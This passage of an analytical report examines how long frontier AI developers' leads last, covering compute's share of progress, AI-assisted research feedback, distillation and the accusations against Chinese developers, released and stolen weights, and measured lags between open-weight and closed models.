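| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the increase in compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the one observed. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80–90%. These percentages depend on the chosen starting point, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero, but the changes in the table don't depend on it. For the small models, better methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, and about half of the improvement came from methods private to their developers.

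This comes close to measuring both the access effect and the performance effect. The 50-fold reduction is the access effect, expressed in operations instead of dollars. If it took all 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, the reduction was about sixfold a year. The algorithmic part of the performance effect is the 0.7 from shared progress, which raises a score of 50% to 67% at fixed compute. The rest of the rise at the frontier came mostly from larger training runs. Hardware improves too slowly to explain much of the growth in training runs in under two years, so most of it must have come from the leaders' bigger budgets.

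### How much the frontier result proves

The result for the best models depends heavily on a few compute figures. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 four months before Llama 2, so Llama 2 was not the frontier in 2023. GPT-4 must be missing from the first period of the data. It probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, so compute grew at most 400-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rather than the 5,000-fold that Mertens and colleagues report.

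The figure for GPT-4.5 looks too high as well. OpenAI has not published it, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from LifeArchitect.ai, which works out at 10^27.6 FLOP. At the 10^17 operations per dollar that Gundlach and colleagues assume, the run would have cost $40 billion. Even if OpenAI got ten times as many operations per dollar, the run would have cost $4 billion, most of the $5 billion that Denain and Wu estimate for all its research and development compute in 2024. An overestimate would also explain why GPT-4.5 appears so inefficient for an OpenAI model in the equation. If the true figure is ten times lower, compute contributed 2.1 to the rise in log-odds, and the unexplained −1.3 shrinks to −0.5.

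Mertens and colleagues anticipated doubts about these estimates and repeated the analysis without them. DeepSeek V3 is then the best model, and compute still accounts for 1.5 of the rise of about 1.8 in log-odds. But they put V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. They seem to have counted all of V3's 671 billion parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion for each token. With Epoch AI's figure and the same β, compute would explain only about 0.6 of the 1.8, and DeepSeek would look much more efficient.

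The study has the least data on the leading companies' secrets. The estimated efficiency advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI over small developers are all positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. OpenAI's central estimate is about ten times a small developer's efficiency, with a 95% interval from roughly one-fifth to more than 500 times. The estimates for Nvidia and Microsoft are much more precise, but both companies owe their high efficiency to fairly small models.

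Minitron 4B also shows why such a model may take more compute to develop than the data indicate. Nvidia made it by removing parts of a larger model and training the remainder on the larger model's outputs. The 10^21.4 FLOP in the data correspond to about 100 billion tokens of training for a model this size, so they appear to exclude the compute used to train the larger model. A follower without a large model to start from could not have done the same with so little compute.

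The estimate of shared progress isn't very stable either. All of the 7.5-fold gain appears between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. Among the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives a gain of only about 2.2-fold, and the data are also consistent with no gain. Splitting those models by size gives about 1.7-fold for the smaller half and 51-fold for the larger. That fits with scale-dependent advances, but each half has only 61 models, so these estimates may mean very little. When Mertens and colleagues tested directly whether compute had become more effective over time, they found no significant change.

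Most of the analysis also uses a single benchmark. On another benchmark, a set of difficult mathematics problems, compute explained a little less of the best models' performance, 73–75%, and shared progress was 11-fold. More importantly, Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. When these models were included, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute. The data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new.

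The study therefore supports the view that compute is necessary at the frontier, though the 80–90% share is probably too high. It also gives good evidence that methods differ between developers, but it can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic had secrets worth a factor of two or fifty.

### AI-assisted research

A developer with the best models can use them to make the next ones. Epoch AI calls this a wildcard because frontier companies can run more copies of better models on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed fixed.

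OpenAI's researchers have taken up such tools very quickly. In OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*, the company reports that the median use of agents in its research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. (Agents are models that carry out tasks of many steps, such as writing and testing a program.)

More use doesn't necessarily mean faster research, so OpenAI also counted how often agents finished the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models. In September, a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks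 that agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

If these tasks were typical of all research work and 46% of that work took no human time, researchers would still have to do the other 54%, so they could work at most 1.9 times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and still have to check the results.

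Agents are also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. At 250 working days a year, the median is $600,000, well above a junior scientist's pay. MiniMax's whole research compute budget of $141 million would cover about 235 researchers at that rate and leave nothing for experiments or training. OpenAI pays only the cost of running its own models, while a follower that rents them pays the list price.

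A month before OpenAI's figures appeared, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's new model scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

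OpenAI counted finished tasks, while Google measured whether overall progress had sped up. Agents could finish half of all coding tasks without speeding up progress much if researchers then had to wait for a free cluster to test the code.

Google's report is harder to reconcile with a later statement by the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu. In an interview on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Things may have changed since the report, but an interview remark is weaker evidence than an assessment with measurements. Both statements could also be true. If new ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort just to keep progress steady, and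 AI may be supplying the increase.

The strongest evidence of a real speed-up comes from Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, METR says that much of the evidence allows several interpretations, and the redactions prevent outsiders from judging between them.

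Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. METR puts AI's share of the acceleration at 80%, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the extra compute brings it below 50%. The argument uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

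A developer that wants to double its progress needs 3.5 times as much labour, counting the work of both people and AI, if its research compute stays the same, but only twice as much if it also doubles that compute. A follower might be able to rent the labour from the leader, but compute for experiments is harder to get, so the same AI model would speed up the leader's research more.

The dispute also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), meeting the threshold requires that capabilities are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and that automation, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a financial filing that it may be about to meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks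 it already has. If Tadepalli is right, it is more doubtful that the second condition is met.

### When feedback lengthens a lead

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI-assisted research would keep accelerating without any growth in compute or staff. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each step is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output grows when an input grows by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

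(return to research) × (gain in research effort from capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

They take the return to research to be about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Capability is measured on an exponential version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its response to better algorithms is about 6.5. The remaining factor, the response of research productivity to capability, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index, such as the gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

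The actual gain seems to be lower than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider this very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, while 15% per point would have meant a more than ninefold gain. They expect the rate to rise, and their September 2026 paper came out before METR's assessment.

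Feedback can lengthen a lead even when it is too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues don't calculate this, but it follows from their equations if the elasticities stay constant. Let x be the product of the three factors. Suppose that two developers keep all their discoveries secret and use only their own models for research, and that the leader always has r times the follower's training compute. The leader's better models find better algorithms, which make its models better again, and in the long run its advantage in effective compute approaches

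r^(1/(1 − x))

At 9% per point, x is about 0.59, and a tenfold advantage in training compute eventually becomes about a 250-fold advantage. At 5% per point, it becomes about a 30-fold advantage. As x approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that if progress accelerated by itself, small differences in technical skill could lead to large gaps in capability.

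This result depends mainly on the assumption of complete secrecy. If every discovery reached the follower immediately, the advantage would stay at tenfold however strong the feedback was. Selling access to the leader's models also limits the advantage, but by less, because followers can then do research with equally good AI but fewer copies of it. Followers lose this help if the leader keeps its best model unreleased.

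Compute may limit the feedback well before it reaches such numbers. AI can propose and program experiments, but they still have to be run on chips. If research labour and experiments can't replace each other, a lab with ten times as much AI labour and the same number of chips will mostly have more experiments waiting to run. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far one can replace the other, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. In Greenblatt's formula, labour can partly replace experiments, since ten times as much labour alone still makes progress 3.5 times as fast.

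A shortage of compute for experiments would slow the leader's acceleration but wouldn't remove the lead, because a follower with a tenth of the budget could run only a tenth as many experiments. The shortage would, however, prevent the leader's advantage from multiplying as the formula describes. A shortage of training compute can have a similar effect if the algorithms AI discovers help only in training runs larger than the leader can carry out.

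AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If each accounts for half of the total, and AI makes one of them need 100 times less compute, the total falls only by about half. They expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then slows down until AI can improve the other process. The leader would pull away during a spurt, and a follower that learned the new methods could start to catch up after the spurt ended.

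The model also includes a revenue loop, in which better AI models earn more money to spend on the chips and data that improve the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual AI companies. The loop favours whoever has the most customers, even if every algorithm is public. It also relieves a shortage of compute, as long as more chips and electricity are available to buy.

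## Whether followers can make up for smaller budgets

A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget can try to make up for it by finding cheaper methods, reproducing the leader's methods, training on the outputs of the leader's models, starting from a model that somebody else has released, paying to use a better model, or stealing one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how far invention, imitation and training on rivals' outputs could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. It concludes from limited evidence that these three approaches probably can't close the gap completely, but doesn't rule it out.

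If a route makes the follower's compute go E times as far as the leader's, the follower's wait shortens to:

τ = ln(B_L / (E·B_F)) / ln g

With constant budgets and g = 3.92, a follower with a tenth of the budget waits 1.7 years if E is 1, about 11 months if E is 3, and six months if E is 5. At E = 10 the formula gives zero, which can't be right for a copy, because the leader's model has to exist before anyone can copy it.

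### Inventing better methods

Only invention could put a follower ahead without any help from the leader. DeepSeek has produced some well-known examples. Its multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. Its group relative policy optimisation is a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. The model answers each question many times, and the training program reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

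A shortage of compute may even encourage this sort of work. Epoch AI suggests that developers with less compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could make training much more efficient, and that they lose less when a training run fails. But the largest spenders can test more ideas at scale and spend more on researchers, and Epoch AI expects them, if anything, to innovate faster.

DeepSeek's record fits that view fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train as DeepSeek V3 and performed significantly worse. So a follower beat one very large spender on efficiency. In the same analysis, Epoch AI guesses that DeepSeek was still about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic in software efficiency.

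DeepSeek also published its methods, which helps the leader as much as anyone. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, still sees an advantage in this openness. Chinese developers build directly on each other's work, while researchers in Silicon Valley share secrets informally with friends, so good ideas may spread faster among the Chinese companies. That could help the followers as a group, even if none of them keeps an advantage over the leader for long.

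### Reproducing a leader's methods

A follower that imitates a method does not have to repeat the searches that led nowhere. Sometimes it learns little more than that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one company makes a breakthrough, others know the effort will be worthwhile and put their own resources into it.

The academics who built RoseTTAFold came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 while knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design, not the exact architecture or training details. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted protein structures match the real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that it used roughly half the compute, 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP compared with 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2.

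Followers can also buy some of what leaders paid to develop. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic check on the result. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) reports that leading American developers pay enormous sums for new environments and that followers later buy them at a steep discount.

Epoch AI doubts that any of this is worth a factor of ten. It cites an economic study in which a 10% increase in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by only 2–3%, though it admits that market value is a loose stand-in for compute efficiency. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so imitation hasn't replaced their own research. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for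 a training run.

Leaders also imitate. They read smaller developers' papers, hire people from universities, and copy each other. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek reported results for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 was ahead on six. Because DeepSeek chose those benchmarks, Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably the better model overall, though not by much.

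OpenAI's o1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten times the estimated 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. The estimate for R1 is much more reliable because DeepSeek disclosed most of the figures needed to calculate it. R1's base model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

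Epoch AI had to reconstruct how much compute the reinforcement learning used. It assumed 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, or about 2 trillion tokens. At eight operations per parameter per token, that comes to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI guessed the number of questions per step from DeepSeek's earlier work, and that number could easily be too high by a factor of two.

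Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost around $1 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. At $2 per GPU-hour, $294,000 buys 147,000 hours, or 5.5% of the time DeepSeek spent on pre-training. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used for reinforcement learning was therefore probably too high, but this hardly affects the total, which stays between 3.4 and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

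The figure for o1 is much less certain. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added relatively little compute afterwards. OpenAI hasn't published the compute for GPT-4o either, so *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) relies on an outside estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that estimate is three times too high, o1 took only three or four times as much compute as R1. If the estimate is right but OpenAI used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the base model, the ratio is about twenty.

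The four-month figure is also uncertain, because OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it. Neither compute estimate includes experiments, and those for R1 began well before o1 appeared. DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients during 2024, and Epoch AI considers building a strong, cheap base model to be most of the difficulty.

OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had also copied o1's outputs. During peer review, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though V3 had trained on web pages that contain some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't used such examples, but said that other groups had since reproduced enough of the recipe to suggest that it works without them.

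The NSA, CISA and FBI take the opposite view. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) lists R1 among the models that DeepSeek trained on outputs from American models. Its list of source models doesn't support this very well, at least for the original R1. Most of the models listed, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, and o1 is not among them.

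R1 is good evidence that a follower can quickly reproduce a simple idea if it already has a strong base model and the new method needs little compute. Neither condition is guaranteed for the next advance, and reinforcement learning now takes much more compute than it did then.

### Distilling a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the original technique, from 2015, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to closed models don't normally reveal these probabilities, but a rival can still collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to predict them. Most people now use "distillation" to mean this second method.

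DeepSeek itself showed how little data this can take. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train smaller models that Alibaba had released. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, they add up to 4 billion tokens. One pass through them with a student of 32 billion parameters takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a four-thousandth of what R1's pre-training took. At 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, it would cost some $8,000. The results that Epoch AI compiled depend strongly on the size of the student:

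| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA Diamond (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

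A student with 7 billion parameters scores less than five points below the teacher on MATH but 22 points below it on GPQA, where the smallest student scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI converts these results into pre-training compute savings of several times for GPQA and hundreds of times or more for MATH. A gap this large suggests that a single benchmark is a poor measure of how much of a teacher's general ability has passed to the student. Also, only the last step was cheap, since Alibaba had already paid to pre-train the students.

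The evidence on broader ability suggests smaller savings. Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they are distilled from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons, but the small models often do much worse on tests of factual recall. Epoch AI concludes, without much confidence, that distillation can cut a follower's compute needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

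How much distillation saves also depends on whether the developer has to train the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that distillation beats ordinary training if a teacher already exists, but only up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the size of the student. If a developer would have to train a teacher for just one student, it is better to train the student directly.

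*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter student model with 0.8 × 10²² FLOP, whereas two ordinary models of similar size took 1.7 × 10²² and 5.6 × 10²². Generating the teacher's predictions took another 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, for use in training three students. Training the teacher had taken 37 × 10²² FLOP. A follower that distils a rival's model avoids this largest use of compute because the rival has already trained the teacher.

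### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies used resellers whose networks mix these requests with ordinary ones. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools, and Moonshot for 3.4 million. DeepSeek's 150,000 included requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer and to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

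Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 per exchange. That is 25 times the amount DeepSeek used to distil R1. Even at $60 per million, OpenAI's price for o1's output, those tokens would have cost $6 million, or about 4% of MiniMax's yearly spending on research compute.

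In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on Olmo, allows for longer exchanges and estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but that DeepSeek's share was enough for a small experiment and would have a negligible effect on its next model.

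The reported traffic has grown a lot since then. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic now counts almost 200 million exchanges across five campaigns, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026).

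Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's commerce ministry rejected the American agencies' advisory as groundless and called distillation a neutral, common practice that American companies also use. There is some support for the claim about American companies. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, quotes Elon Musk's court testimony that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Evidence that American companies also distil doesn't rebut the charge about false accounts, which Sokhansanj considers the stronger legal complaint.

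### How much of the followers' progress comes from distillation

The American agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Anthropic says the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It uses this to defend export controls on chips, which that progress would otherwise make look ineffective. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic has published a measurement of how much worse the Chinese models would have been without the distilled data.

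Beren (2026), whose company Zyphra also distils, thinks the effect of distillation is much smaller in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. In this account, distilled data mainly helps a model solve enough problems for reinforcement learning to start working. The larger gains then come from the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. DeepSeek's R1-Zero managed without distilled data at the start, although less efficiently. Western companies pay human experts to write out solutions, and Chinese companies could do the same, but they distil because it is cheaper and easier.

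Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, also expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers of open models have struggled to make use of newer ones. He doubts that Claude Fable 5 contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3, because too little time passed between the two models. The American agencies state that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data for K3. They and Lambert can't both be right about how important Fable 5 was to K3, and the public evidence doesn't settle it.

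Benchmark results can't settle it either. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from a policy organisation that wants stronger protection for American models, warns that a narrowing gap doesn't show how much of the progress came from distillation and how much from the Chinese companies' own engineering. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek, with by far the fewest recorded exchanges, makes some of China's most powerful models, though it may have used other American models more than Claude. The growth in traffic suggests that the companies find the data useful, but it costs so little compared with a training run that they would collect it even if the benefit were modest.

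Beren's argument and Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving can both be right, because a shortcut can save a lot of compute today and still be replaceable. If Anthropic cut off all such access tomorrow, the followers would probably lose some months while they paid for human data or ran less efficient reinforcement learning, and then continue much as before.

### Released weights

When a developer releases a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can download the finished model and pay only for the chips needed to run it. Followers can also modify it for much less than it would cost to train their own. For a developer whose own models are worse, adopting the released model is the largest single step forward available. A leader with a better model gains much less, though it can still study the design.

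Followers outside China benefit too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling independently, then used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the next stage of training. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms prohibit using their models this way, so an open model was the legal alternative.

How much followers gain from open models depends on other companies' decisions to release them. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. Baidu moved toward openness and released a model in 2025, partly in response to R1. Released models also bring followers only as far as the best open model, which has usually been some months behind the frontier.

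### Paid access

Pilz and colleagues point out that customers who pay to use a model don't get its weights, so the seller can charge for each use and add safeguards against misuse. Such access may be enough for a company that only wants to build a product, and it requires no training budget.

Paid access to another company's model partly makes up for a shortage of chips when a company wants to develop its own models. Some Chinese developers have more money than they can spend on hardware because export controls restrict supply. Lambert observes that they can get access to a banned interface far more easily than they can smuggle tens of thousands of GPUs, and they can pay as they go. They can use the rented model to clean data, write code and grade answers. The American agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its internal software work as well as for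 training data.

This kind of access helps a follower more than the leader in one respect, because the leader already had the model. But the follower's payment includes profit for the leader, which the leader can spend on its next training run.

### Stealing a model

Stealing a closed model's weights would transfer everything that releasing them does, but only to the thief. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as actors who might try, but give no example of a successful theft. Distillation is also commonly called "theft", but Sokhansanj explains that someone who distils a model sees only its answers and never obtains the weights or source code.

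A follower that stole a model's weights would save the whole cost of training and of the experiments that preceded it. It would still need chips to run the model and staff who understood the model well enough to improve it. The weights don't include the training data or a record of how the developer arrived at its methods.

### Why copying doesn't produce a new leader

Even a follower that copies the leader's model perfectly soon falls behind again. Suppose that a leader trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, and that a follower with a tenth of the budget steals it, which brings the two level. A year later, the leader's budget buys 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a new model. The follower's budget buys 3.9 × 10²⁴, and even if the follower can add all of this to the stolen model, the total is only 1.4 × 10²⁵. The leader is ahead by a factor of 2.8, and after another year by a factor of more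 than five. The follower would have to steal again to catch up, and at best it would draw level each time.

Distillation usually transfers less than that, and Busbridge and colleagues' result suggests that distillation loses its advantage over ordinary training once the follower has enough compute of its own. To surpass the leader's models, the follower needs better methods or more compute. In reinforcement learning, it has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the compute.

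If distillation narrows the gap by a factor of three to five, a tenfold gap becomes a gap of two to three and a half. The follower then waits six to eleven months if budgets stay constant, or three to five and a half months if both budgets grow 3.57-fold a year. At the shorter end, collecting the data and training the model may take longer than the calculated wait.

A distilled model can still surpass the model it learned from. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was better than the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation inside the company. A follower might do something similar with a rival's model if it added a strong idea of its own, and copying would leave it more money to look for one. Epoch AI also accepts that catching up makes it easier to overtake later. But the follower would have to overtake the leader's next model, which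 may already be in training when the follower starts to copy the current one.

### What leaders do to limit copying

Leaders have become more secretive about their methods. In 2019 OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost none of this. Pilz and colleagues think frontier advances now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change jobs.

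Companies also hide their models' intermediate reasoning, which is better training material than the final answer. OpenAI didn't show o1's reasoning to users by default. Google initially showed the reasoning of its Gemini models but then stopped, which Lambert attributes to fear of distillation.

Anthropic counters mass collection with programs that look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of near-identical prompts from coordinated accounts. It also shares information with other companies. The American agencies recommend also subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Such measures make copying harder but don't prevent it. Anthropic found one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned one, another took its place. Lambert considers a complete block almost impossible as long as the best models are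 on sale.

A leader can instead keep its best model to itself or to selected customers. Followers can't start to distil the model until its wider release, so delaying that release by six months lengthens a lag that depends on distillation by about six months. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that restricted releases would be only a temporary setback, and would hurt independent Chinese companies more than large ones such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data. The leader also gives up revenue during the delay that could help fund its next model.

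## How long leads have lasted

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model scored as well as the best closed model from three months earlier. Larger budgets and secret methods lengthen this lag, while copying and shared research shorten it, so a measured lag shows only their combined effect. Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, because scores and release dates are public and most training budgets aren't. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two months to ten, and much of that range comes from differences in method.

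### Looking back and waiting

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) used version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to identify every open-weight model that scored higher than all earlier open-weight models. Of 324 models, 23 qualified. For each, yaroslavvb counted the months between its release and that of the earliest closed model with at least the same score. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

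But GPT-5.4 was no longer the best closed model. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, which scored 60, about a week before GLM-5.2 came out. The 3.4 months was measured back from a follower's release, so it covers only a level that followers had already reached. The time open-weight developers would need to reach 60 couldn't be measured until one of them did.

The wait turned out to be between 12 and 21 weeks. On 1 September the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was still two points behind Fable 5 on a slightly newer version of the index, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. On that scale Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, scored 337. The first closed model to reach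 337 was Fable 5.1, so K3.1 Pro had passed the original Fable 5. (This assumes that the two scales would agree about when that happened.)

K3.1 Pro also shows how much the choice of date matters. Raschka puts it 64 days behind Fable 5.1 on the day Moonshot published the weights and 93 days behind on 3 December. The scores were the same, but 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The average lag over every day is therefore longer than the average over release days only. Moonshot had also offered K3.1 Pro as an online service since October. The lag is less than two months if it is measured to when Moonshot had the capability rather than to when others could download the model.

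A single release can yield several lags even when the dates are clear. In the table of scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Kimi K2.6 has 151.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to reach that level, five months before K2.6, so the lag measured from K2.6's own score is five months. K2.6 was also the first open-weight model in the table to pass 150, the score of GPT-5, which was released 8.4 months earlier. Measured from GPT-5's score, the lag for open-weight models is therefore 8.4 months.

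Small errors in the scores can also change the measured lag by months. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2, which puts it 5.7 months behind GPT-5. If it had scored one point lower, it would only have matched OpenAI's o3, and the lag would have been 9.4 months. Epoch AI's interval for K2.5 runs from 145 to 155.

### Which tests

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, has the smallest lag in yaroslavvb's data, at 2.2 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same model that month and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on hacking and found lags between those two estimates.

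| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | over 7 months | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, aggregate capability | about 8 months | no figure |

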